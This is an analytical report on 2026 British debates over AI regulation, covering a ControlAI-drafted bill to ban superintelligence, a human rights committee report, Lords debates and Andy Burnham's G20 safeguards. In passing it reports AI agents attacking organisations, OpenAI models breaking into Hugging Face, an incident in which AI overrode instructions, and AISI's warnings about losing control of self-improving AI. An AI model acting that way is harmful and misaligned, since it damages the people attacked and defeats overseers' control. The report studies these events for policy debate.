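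He also told MPs that "we need to take back control" and that a truly sovereign country could not allow such a threat to develop inside its borders. "Take back control" was the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union. It was a surprising phrase for a Labour MP, but it let him appeal to members who distrust international schemes while proposing an international treaty. The passages Pinsent Masons quotes are about security and do not mention extinction. The word does not appear in the draft bill either.

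Sobel had mentioned extinction in July, when he announced the bill in PoliticsHome. He also admitted that the bill might not produce an international agreement by itself. But he expected it to "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep", which it could do without passing. He called the Hugging Face attack an early warning and said there might not be many more.

Sobel's strongest support in July came from Geoffrey Irving, who had until recently been AISI's chief scientist. Irving thought the best plan was not to build superintelligence yet, and that "the world should try hard to realise that plan". His view is harder to dismiss than a campaign group's warning because he had helped to run the government's own testing. Sobel claimed that his bill would help put the plan into practice.

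Irving, however, said "yet", and the draft has no equivalent. The October 2025 call for a prohibition, which Sobel signed, included conditions for lifting it. Stuart Russell denied that it was a ban in the usual sense and called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", as quoted in The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Under ControlAI's draft, a developer cannot obtain permission by proving that a system is safe. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would probably be illegal, because it could overpower the state if told to. Parliament could repeal the law when the science improved, but a clause setting out conditions for lifting the ban would have matched the October call and been easier to defend.

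### Darren Jones asks for something else

The day after Sobel's speech, AI risk dominated the news for other reasons. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted his estimate of the chance that AI would kill everyone. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". At Prime Minister's Questions, the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, asked Burnham about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also make the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

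Darren Jones, a Labour MP and former Cabinet Office minister, then published an open letter to Burnham and to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He noted that some people feared the end of humanity, while others suspected the companies of using the warnings as marketing before they sold shares to the public. "Either way, governments must now step in," he wrote. This is too quick, because if the warnings were only marketing, a financial regulator could deal with them and nobody would need a treaty. His argument works if he meant that governments cannot tell which is true and should not rely on the companies to tell them.

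Jones asked for a treaty "for the regulated and safe development of superintelligence", and added that he did not want a ban on innovation or science. Mondaq fairly counts him among a growing number of parliamentarians worried about AI safety, but he and Sobel wanted nearly opposite things. Sobel's bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence, while Jones's treaty would set rules for developing it. If Sobel is right that nobody knows how to control such a system, no present developer could honestly meet a strict safety rule, and the two policies would have much the same effect for now. Their effects would differ if the rules were weak, or if developers later learned how to control such a system.

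A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI was the best-funded institute of its kind and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. The spokesperson also said that no country could tackle these risks alone, which supports Jones's request, but did not mention a treaty.

### The letter to Burnham

The MPs and peers sent their letter, dated 11 September, to Burnham alone. They asked him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. ControlAI published the letter, and the Guardian was the first to report it.

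Stan names several of the signatories, including John McDonnell, Lord Goldsmith and Lord Butler, who had already supported ControlAI's statement. Baroness Foster, who had called for a prohibition in the Lords in January, also signed, as did Floella Benjamin, a peer whom most British people know as a children's television presenter. The signatories included members of Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. Unlike ControlAI's main list, the letter had no signatories from the devolved legislatures, so it is a better measure of support at Westminster.

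The signatories asked for "a coalition of the willing to tackle this national and international security threat". Such a coalition is easier to assemble than a universal treaty because it can start without the countries that object, but the countries most likely to object to a ban on superintelligence are also the most likely to build it. A ban agreed only by Canada and Norway, for example, would not slow any leading company. The coalition would need some way to put pressure on the United States and China. The ideal agreement in ControlAI's draft would let members take measures to induce others to join, but the draft does not specify any.

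*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on 8 September, ahead of Sobel's speech, that ministers did not consider the bill the "right approach" but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. The letter's signatories were therefore asking Burnham to reverse a decision his government had announced three days earlier.

Sobel told the Guardian that he wanted Burnham to set "a clear framework where superintelligent AI cannot be created". Burnham presented his plan for the G20 at the end of November. It contained four safety principles but no ban, which made it closer to Jones's letter than to the signatories' letter.

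### The second reading on 13 November

The Commons listed the bill for second reading on Friday 13 November. Mondaq called it arguably the most significant legislative move on AI safety in the UK to date, but said it was unlikely to progress much further without government support.

It is unclear what happened that day. Most likely, either MPs did not reach the bill or one of them objected to it, as usually happens to Ten Minute Rule bills that ministers oppose. If Parliament had not printed a text by then, the bill could not have gone ahead anyway. A successful second reading would have been a serious defeat for the government, and nothing in Burnham's announcement two weeks later suggests there had been one.

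### Is the definition too vague?

The first objection is that it is unclear what the bill would ban. Baroness Lloyd had told peers in January that the definition was in dispute. People should be able to find out whether an act is a crime before they do it, and the two examples above show that a developer might not be able to.

Supporters could reply that the law has dealt with this kind of problem before. ControlAI seems to have modelled part of its draft on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also covers precursors and allows "challenge inspections". The convention defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose, because many poisonous substances have ordinary industrial uses. That definition is not especially precise, but it has been workable. However, the convention also lists particular chemicals and quantities, which a factory manager can check. An AI developer would have nothing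 similar until the Home Secretary made regulations.

A numerical threshold would be clearer, because a company can calculate before training whether it will use 10²⁵ operations. But it would measure computing power rather than danger, and as methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing power. That is presumably why the American bill would have the figure adjusted every year. A threshold might still be useful in the British draft as a minimum. Developers below it would be exempt from the rules on precursors, which would protect most of the specialised AI that Sobel wants to encourage.

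The draft's vagueness is therefore a good reason to rewrite it, but not to give up on a ban. It is more worrying that one minister would settle the details. Most regulations under the draft, including the first rules on how companies may train their models, would take effect unless MPs or peers voted to stop them. Members who signed the letter were asking Parliament to give that minister a great deal of discretion over an industry.

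### Would a British ban achieve anything?

The draft creates no offence for work done wholly outside the UK, so the ban would not protect Britain from a superintelligence built in California.

The ban would still have more effect in the UK than critics might expect. Work counts as British if a substantial part of the technical, computing or organisational steps takes place in the UK, and directing such work also counts. Google DeepMind could not avoid the ban by training a model in an American data centre while its researchers in London designed it. It would have to move the researchers too. Some would refuse to go, which might slow one of the leading developers for a while, but its competitors would carry on.

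Sobel answers that the bill is a first step towards a treaty. Westminster Brief records that Lord Hunt made a similar case in January, using the Warnock committee as an example, which he said "helped set a global standard". A government that has banned something can also ask others to ban it without looking hypocritical.

A ban on superintelligence alone would at first burden Britain as little as Warnock's limit did. But the rules on precursors would affect hacking tools, automated research and perhaps every new general-purpose model as soon as the law came into force, three months after it passed. The benefit of those rules, however, would depend on other countries.

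The bill could have reduced this problem by bringing its two parts into force separately. The ban on superintelligence could have started at once, while the stricter rules on precursors waited until a certain number of other countries had adopted them. Monitoring of computing power might have started before those rules, because it is cheap and inspectors would learn from it how to check an agreement. The objection would then have been much weaker, because Britain would have given up very little by going first. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in the American Congress in late September, but it has little chance of passing while the Republicans are in control, so the stricter rules in Britain could have been delayed for some time.

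### Should a campaign group write a bill?

ControlAI wrote the bill, briefed the members who support it and published the letter asking the Prime Minister to adopt it. That is a lot of influence for an unelected organisation, and it could make Sobel look like only its messenger.

Backbenchers have no government lawyers to draft their bills, and charities have long drafted private members' bills for them. Outside drafting is most worrying when members hide it or the drafter stands to profit, and neither seems to apply here. ControlAI put its name on the text and published it before the speech, and Lord Hunt had thanked ControlAI in the Lords (Hansard, 2026). Sobel had also called for a law against the pursuit of superintelligence nine months before he introduced this bill, so he was not merely presenting someone else's idea.

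The better complaint is about the quality of the drafting. A government bill goes through consultation, an estimate of its costs and several rounds of checking by professional drafters. ControlAI's text has mistakes that such checks should catch. The clause that sets the fine for breaking the rules on dangerous skills refers to the wrong subsection, one that requires the Home Secretary to review their own assessment. Read literally, the clause would leave courts unable to fine a company that broke those rules. Another clause refers to a subsection that does not exist. ControlAI may have corrected these errors since, and a committee of MPs could do so in an afternoon.

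A committee would need much longer to decide whether a security firm's hacking tool should count as a step towards superintelligence, or whether AISI should be exempt. ControlAI has good reason to draw the ban widely, because it believes that a ban that is too narrow could lead to everyone's death. Somebody with other concerns also has to test the text. This would normally happen in committee, which a private member's bill reaches only after its second reading.

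## The case for an AI law that does not rest on extinction risk

On 14 September 2026, six days after introducing his bill to ban superintelligence, Alex Sobel presented a report that called for a much broader AI law on different grounds. He presented it as chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members were mostly worried about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions about them. Many parliamentarians want an AI law for reasons like these. Some critics of the extinction campaigns think such reasons should come first, because talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming.

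The members who rely on present harms got further with ministers on chatbots than Sobel did, but no further on a general law. This only partly supports the idea that present harms make a more persuasive argument.

### What the human rights committee heard

The committee began its inquiry in July 2025, focusing on privacy and bias. Privacy International and Big Brother Watch, two groups that campaign against surveillance, were among the first witnesses. Witnesses told members that the government's "deregulatory" approach would fail to deal with harms that AI can repeat on a huge scale, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*.

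Extinction also came up early in the inquiry. Lord Alton, then chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on the "existential threats posed by AI" (Alton, 2025, *joint committee on human rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*). The committee also called Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written a book on superintelligence, and wondered what Hawking's prediction that machines would supersede people meant for the human race.

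In early 2026 members questioned Google, Meta, Microsoft, three regulators and LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI. The last witness listed in UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* is Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who appeared on 25 February. Not all the witnesses wanted a new law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

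### Nobody can stop a release

At the last hearing, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which British regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks before its release. The transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that he could name only one relevant set of rules, on automated decisions about people. He said that in most other areas regulators check companies' compliance afterwards. Chakrabarti pointed out that medicines need approval first. Narayan thought AI was more like the internet, and added that AISI tests models before release, though companies can refuse.

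Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then asked whether the government had finished the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that her committee's predecessor had requested in 2023. Narayan replied that he had not seen any single review of that kind. He said his department had found one gap, in online safety, and was acting on it, but he could not speak for regulators outside his department.

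The committee concluded that existing law puts most of the responsibility on organisations that use AI and very little on those that build it. Suppose an employer buys a program that sorts job applications, and the developer trained it on records from firms that rarely hired women. The employer is liable if the program discriminates, but a rejected applicant may never learn that a program was used. The Equality Act may not apply to the developer, because it doesn't cover dealings between businesses, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The Human Rights Act binds only public authorities. Product liability rules cover AI only if it is part of a physical object, and the developer's contract with the employer may exclude liability.

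Campaigners on extinction risk also want duties on developers, but for a different reason. Ministers prefer to regulate most AI "at the point of use". On this question the human rights committee was much closer to ControlAI than to the government.

### One regulator and a list of prohibitions

The committee asked for an AI bill that would grade systems by risk and put heavier duties on the riskier ones. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Companies would have to tell people when AI was making decisions that significantly affected them. The committee also wanted the law to make clear that a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person has no meaningful influence on the decision. ControlAI's draft bill leaves a similar loophole for automated research.

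A single statutory body would oversee all this. It would test systems, issue binding codes, punish companies that broke them and order risky products off the market. It could also order remedies for individuals such as the rejected applicant, who probably cannot afford to sue. AISI would get its own legal basis, and developers of powerful models would have to submit new models to it.

In June, Lord Tarassenko had already argued for that last change, telling peers that a future government could close AISI overnight. He had prepared a private member's bill to make AISI independent, but it was not drawn in the ballot. Narayan had told the committee in February that he saw no reason to change AISI's design, since it already had better access to unreleased models than any comparable body.

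Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubt that one body would know enough about sectors as different as health and law. They also point out that developers keep updating AI after its release. This is a serious problem for prior approval, because a program approved in January might be different by June. The regulator could require new approval only for major changes, but someone would have to define which changes are major.

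The government was due to reply by 14 November. The deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The group joined other organisations in writing to the Prime Minister to complain.

### How far loss of control features

The committee concentrated on the rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy. It also considered AI systems that nobody can fully predict and harms that spread beyond human control. It cited OpenAI's security incident of July 2026 as evidence that AI can override instructions. The incident happened nearly five months after the final hearing, so the committee must have added it while preparing the report.

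This lesser concern still led to the committee's most drastic proposal. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* includes among the proposed prohibitions the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which may be able to evade human control. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, and leading companies are openly trying to build it, so a ban that included AGI would go further than the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

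It is harder to tell how firmly the committee meant this. It wanted a public consultation on the details of every prohibition. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), gives subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling or biometric data as examples and does not mention superintelligence. Sobel's comment there is about people knowing when AI affects them and getting redress when it goes wrong. If the chair had wanted to use the report to promote his own bill, he would surely have mentioned the ban.

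Sobel's two roles could still make a reader suspicious, but Alton was chairing when the hearings ended, and members had asked about existential risk before Sobel took over. The committee also has up to 12 members, so Sobel could not have written the recommendation alone. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative member who questioned Narayan in February, later backed Sobel's shutdown power, but that is weak evidence of what the rest of the committee thought.

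### Lord Holmes's debate

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has pressed for a general AI law for longer than Sobel. In 2023 and again in 2025, he introduced a private member's bill to create an AI Authority, which would have coordinated existing regulators and looked for gaps between them. At an earlier event he held on the subject, a Trades Union Congress officer said AI was making work more intense and giving workers less control over it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords Holmes warns of increasingly urgent need to regulate AI*.

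In a question for short debate on 4 June 2026, Holmes asked what the government thought of the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He talked about young people whom AI had rejected for jobs without their knowledge, and about benefit claimants and artists. He wanted general principles in law, a responsible officer for AI in each business, and labels to help artists protect their work. He did not mention extinction or press for a single regulator.

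Sixteen other peers spoke before the minister, most for about two minutes. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, said that the problems AI was causing lawyers, such as bias, confidentiality and copyright, were exactly the same elsewhere, so one set of principles should cover them all. Three Conservatives opposed a single regulator. Lord Harper wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles, and Lord Markham thought no single body could cover everything from defence to the media. Lord Young of Acton wanted no new regulator, because small companies, unlike large ones, cannot afford compliance departments.

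The Labour peer Baroness Antrobus gave the most serious example of a present harm. She said that in March American weapons had hit a primary school in southern Iran and killed more than 150 people, mostly schoolgirls. People had blamed AI, but she blamed a targeting system that made 1,000 decisions an hour, too fast for anyone to check whether its database was out of date. She concluded that warfare needed its own rules, which is an argument against relying on one law for everything.

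Baroness Lloyd, the technology minister, replied that AI has many uses and that regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. In January the government had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for safe innovation with AI. When Harper asked why ministers had dropped their original promise to legislate, Lloyd repeated the argument about sectors. That is a reason for hospitals and banks to have different rules, but not for Labour to drop the binding rules it had promised for the developers who supply both. Holmes then asked about the weakest point in the government's approach, which is what happens in a sector with no competent regulator.

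Holmes's argument from everyday harms therefore got much the same answer as Lord Hunt's argument from superintelligence had in January. Public support for a regulator also doesn't seem to depend on which argument is made. Lord Clement-Jones cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and ControlAI's poll had also found a large majority for one.

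### The vote on chatbots

Members who concentrated on one harm did better. The Online Safety Act covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users interact with each other, but a chatbot that fits none of these categories could fall outside it. Narayan told the human rights committee that ministers had met bereaved families and were seeking a power in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring such chatbots within the rules. The power was "permissive", so ministers could choose whether to use it.

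In March, peers went further and passed Baroness Kidron's amendment on chatbots to the same bill by 203 votes to 148. The amendment also needed the Commons' agreement, and it is unclear whether any of her wording became law. In September, the human rights committee still found that it was not clear who regulates chatbots, though its evidence may have predated the vote.

Kidron had at least won a recorded vote, which Sobel never got on his shutdown clause. She also had advantages that had little to do with the probability of the harm she warned about. Families could describe what had happened to their children, the bill already dealt with crime, and ministers had admitted there was a gap. ControlAI cannot point to any victims of superintelligence. Holmes and the human rights committee could describe many people who had been harmed, but they asked for a law covering the whole economy and were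 no more successful than ControlAI. The scope of what members asked for seems to have mattered at least as much as their reasons for asking.

### The charge of distraction

The charge that outside groups captured policy in 2023 concerned who had influence. People with very different politics also complain that the focus on extinction risk leads politicians to neglect other issues.

In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, objected to the open letter calling for a six-month pause. They argued that its supporters were ignoring the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. That October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, complained to Rishi Sunak that his summit focused too much on remote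 existential risks, and that the companies building the systems were helping to shape the rules. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee gave a similar warning in 2024.

Narayan has made the complaint for the government. He told the human rights committee that the conversation at Bletchley had been "very insular, elite", with about 250 people discussing very long-term risks and opportunities. He preferred the summit he had just attended in India, where governments had discussed child safety and violence against women and girls. But Chakrabarti and Onwurah were asking him about present harms too, and he had no general law to offer. A minister can cite present harms as a reason not to legislate on superintelligence, then avoid a general AI law by dealing with those harms one at a time.

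The critics' best evidence concerns funding and the scope of legislation. The government has funded AISI generously, while the human rights committee heard that regulators dealing with everyday harms may lack money, staff and legal powers. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness complained that the AI bill Labour had promised was meant for "tomorrow's models, not today's", and would be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. ControlAI asks ministers to keep that promise, but if they kept it in the narrowest way, the bill would not help the woman whose job application a program rejected.

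A weaker argument is that extinction talk suits large companies because it could lead to licences that only they can afford. Young made the same point about cost against Holmes's kind of law, so it applies to almost any regulation. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that Meta and Microsoft told the human rights committee they would welcome more consistent standards across the world. Such standards might also suit a large company, but a ban on superintelligence would suit it much less, because it would forbid what several of these companies say they are trying to build.

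### Do the two concerns compete?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

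This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about Parliament, because a reader can take on one worry without giving up another, while a minister has to decide which bill gets time in the Commons. Hunt used his one short debate of the year on superintelligence, and Holmes used his on a general AI law. But Hunt probably would not have asked about recruitment software if he had never heard of superintelligence.

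Many of the same people support both causes. Clement-Jones proposed a shutdown power and has also backed Holmes. Kidron spoke for PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind. In Holmes's debate, the Bishop of Hereford warned of "potentially catastrophic" risks that no single sector could handle. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, said in the same debate that he had joined ControlAI's campaign, and asked why ministers had dropped binding regulation for a weaker approach. Outside Britain, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, warned on 7 September that AI could become an "existential risk to humanity", according to WAM's *UN calls on countries hosting AI technologies, supply chains to work together* (2026). In the same speech, he complained that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI.

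Lord Rees takes a position between the two. He helped bring existential risk into Parliament in 2017, but he said in Holmes's debate that talk of human extinction "may be an exaggeration". He worried less about a takeover by superintelligence than about breakdown or sabotage in electricity grids, GPS and the internet, which could spread around the world. A law against that danger would have to cover criminals using ordinary software as well as the leading AI companies.

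The best reply to the charge that extinction risk distracts from AI's other harms is that ministers have passed no law on either. If fear of extinction had crowded out everything else, Britain would by now have strict rules for frontier models and none to protect job applicants. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch pointed to a different cause, describing the government's outlook as "very optimistic and commercial-focused", Computer Weekly reported. Extinction campaigners make much the same complaint.

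Campaigners on extinction risk and campaigners on present harms could back one bill, but its scope would matter more to the second group. The human rights committee's version would require developers to submit powerful models for testing, which is a large part of what ControlAI's signatories asked for. But a law limited to the most powerful models would do very little for people rejected by a cheap recruitment program, so campaigners on present harms have reason to be wary of such a law, even if they share the fear behind it.

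## What the government did, and whether the campaigns caused it

Labour took office in July 2024 having promised to regulate a handful of AI companies by law. By December 2026 it had not introduced the law, but its second Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was warning that AI might soon advance beyond human control and was asking the world's largest economies to agree on safeguards. Campaigners had wanted both a law and an international agreement, so it looks as if they won half of what they asked for. It is much harder to say whether they caused it, because in the same few months AI agents attacked organisations around the world, the government's own researchers grew more worried, and the heads of AI companies started asking for restraint.

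### How the promise of a law faded

Ministers softened the promise within two weeks of the election. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, they said only that they would seek appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models, and they listed no AI bill for the session.

The government changed direction more visibly in February 2025. Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the text agreed at the Paris summit, and days later the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on serious security risks, such as the use of AI to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and not on bias or free speech. The Guardian reported the same month that ministers had delayed the AI bill, partly to stay in line with Donald Trump's new administration. The renaming did little harm to the campaigners'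 cause, because the institute kept studying loss of control over AI.

By the summer of 2026 the government's promise to legislate had become conditional. On 16 July, just after the minister had told the Lords about a "regulation for growth Bill", a peer asked when there would be AI regulation and pointed out that AISI cannot compel companies to engage with it. The minister replied that "we will legislate where we need to" and that the best rules were specific to each sector, as Westminster Brief records. Lord Clement-Jones noted that the government had followed Australia on keeping under-16s off social media, and asked whether it would also follow it in adopting mandatory AI standards. She answered by citing investment in data centres and training for 10 million workers. When another peer asked whether the new Prime Minister was aware of this approach and supported it, she did not say.

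Saying it will legislate "where we need to" commits the government to nothing, although Labour had already decided in its manifesto that binding rules for the most powerful models were needed. No minister seems to have publicly withdrawn the manifesto pledge. Labour could still keep it, since the next general election is not due until 2029.

### A seat in the Cabinet and a ban that wasn't

Burnham replaced Keir Starmer that July. AI looked "largely peripheral" to him at the time, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* But he brought the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, into the Cabinet and rearranged the departments. AI had belonged to the technology department, but by October Narayan was speaking for the Cabinet Office and for a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. That brought AI policy closer to both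 the Prime Minister and the officials whose job is to promote business.

At Labour's autumn conference, Burnham said he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to put AI "centre stage" and follow this with a new global code (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). At the same conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", claiming that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the power and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

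John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating English law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, but it is unlikely to be committing a crime, and a developer with licences may train any model it likes. The courts have hardly tested this. Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator but dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. Copyright makes it expensive to build a frontier model in Britain but does not ban it, and the government is spending money to fix the shortage of data centres. If Narayan were right that nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, the part of Alex Sobel's bill that bans it would do the country no harm, and Narayan would need another reason to oppose it.

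Narayan (2026) was more careful on 12 October, when he promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary" but announced no frontier AI bill. He argued that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, he said, but they achieved little until the state created an inspectorate in 1833, at first with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. He presented AISI, which has more than a hundred technical experts, as the modern equivalent.

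The history supports his critics more than it supports him. The factory inspectors of 1833 were appointed under an Act of Parliament that let them enter mills and enforce its rules. AISI has the experts but none of these powers, as peers had complained in July.

### The announcement of 30 November

Burnham set out his policy to the Commons Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the select committees question the Prime Minister. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. He told the chairs that this had "come a lot closer in recent months" (Associated Press, 2026) and called it a tipping point. He also said it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

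He wants other countries to agree to four "guardrails", which 10 Downing Street set out as follows:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers share what they know about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents promptly.
- Experts from outside the companies can verify that developers are keeping those risks under control.
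- People can trust AI to serve the public good, particularly in science and medicine, and not to fall into the wrong hands.

Leaders would adopt the agreement, to be called the Manchester Compact, at the G20 summit in Manchester. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the dates as 27–28 November 2027. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act, so AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and share its expertise with other countries. He would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, to pursue its opportunities as well as manage it safely.

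The money came from the Budget, which added £500 million to the £200 million from the last Spending Review to pay for tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and better protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street did not say how much of this was for AISI. The Associated Press reports that AISI's American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's, which puts AISI's at roughly $80 million. Unless the £500 million is spread over many years, most of it is probably for defending computers rather than testing frontier models.

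Part of the package dealt with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and the state pension. Burnham said the attackers seemed to have used AI tools. He ordered an investigation into the cause, a review of the lessons for the rest of government, and a rapid check of every department's defences. The government would also amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but only to commit to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services. Two days later, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience".

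None of this obliges an AI company to do anything. Downing Street asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. The G20 works by consensus, and its agreements are political promises, not treaties. The announcement doesn't mention "superintelligence" or "extinction". Its central principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, would rule out the uncontrollable system campaigners fear, but a company that believed it could control a superintelligence could support the principle and still try to build one.

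### What AISI told the Prime Minister

The AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Burnikell, signed the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, and Burnham had it published the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026; de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). De Zoete had advised Rishi Sunak on AI at the time of the Bletchley summit.

They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, they also warned that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way.

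Their evidence came partly from the companies. According to Inc. Russia's summary, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic had not yet seen a fully autonomous process for building new models. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

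De Zoete and Burnikell argued that partial automation is already dangerous. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking, and mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. The companies also use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so a government could find out late. AISI planned to publish draft standards within weeks, which would be voluntary and cover monitoring, openness about automated research, and managing risk.

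The two directors acknowledged that shortages of computing power or training data might slow AI development, and that many of their figures were the companies' own estimates. The letter therefore gives better support for independent access to the companies' research than for predictions about 2027.

### What campaigners asked for and what they got

The campaigns' requests had changed little since January. That month, according to Westminster Brief, Lord Fairfax asked for recognition, a ban and an international agreement. Other members also asked for an emergency shutdown power and the binding regulation Labour had promised.

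| Request | Who made it | The government's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise superintelligence as a threat to security or survival | Fairfax; more than 125 legislators through ControlAI's statement (on security) | Burnham warned that AI might improve itself in ways nobody could control. He made no formal declaration about superintelligence. |
| Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | The same legislators | No frontier AI bill. Ministers would legislate "wherever necessary", and AISI was preparing voluntary standards. |
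| A ban on superintelligence | Fairfax; Sobel; more than 70 MPs and peers | Refused on 8 September. Narayan later claimed that Britain had in effect banned it already. |
| A power to shut down AI systems and data centres | Sobel and 11 other MPs; Clement-Jones | Refused on 11 September. The government's own amendment in October was about investigating AI incidents. |
| An international agreement | Fairfax and the September signatories, for a prohibition; Lord Hunt, for a moratorium | Adopted as an aim, in the form of a compact on safety without a prohibition or a moratorium. |

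The government moved furthest on the request that required the least domestic action. It refused or postponed every request that would have needed a new British law, except for the October amendment, which gave campaigners something different from what they had asked for. On recognition, campaigners could fairly say that a Prime Minister who talks about losing control of AI has accepted much of their argument, though he has not drawn their conclusion from it.

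### Rival explanations

A cause has to come before its effect, so it helps to set the government's moves beside everything else that was happening.

| When | What might have influenced ministers | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Trump's new administration opposes strict AI rules | Puts off the AI bill; renames AISI |
| January 2026 | Peers quote warnings from MI5 and AISI; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says he would back a pause if everyone else joined | Keeps its policy |
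| By early May 2026 | ControlAI briefs the Prime Minister's office | Keeps its policy |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Burnham takes office and promotes Narayan; the minister in the Lords repeats the existing policy |
| September to early October 2026 | Sobel's bill; the letter to Burnham; company heads call for "pacing"; reports of AI agents attacking government bodies abroad | Refuses the ban and the shutdown power; promises to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency |
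| Mid-October 2026 | Peers' amendments to the cyber security bill; further AI incidents | Sets up an incident team; tables its own AI amendment |
| November 2026 | Warnings from cyber security officials and the Bank of England; Dario Amodei's proposals for AI laws; the DWP attack (disclosed on the 28th); AISI's letter (the 29th) | Announces the package of the 30th |

The government's wish for growth and pressure from Washington best explain why there was no law. Both were present throughout, and the minister's answer on 16 July was mostly about growth. They cannot explain why Burnham started talking about guardrails, a word Trump had mocked in September by posting that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But they may well explain the form Burnham's policy took. He disagreed with Trump about the danger but imposed no duty on any American company, and he chose a forum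 in which the United States would have to consent. The October amendment may be an exception, because it might let ministers inspect foreign developers.

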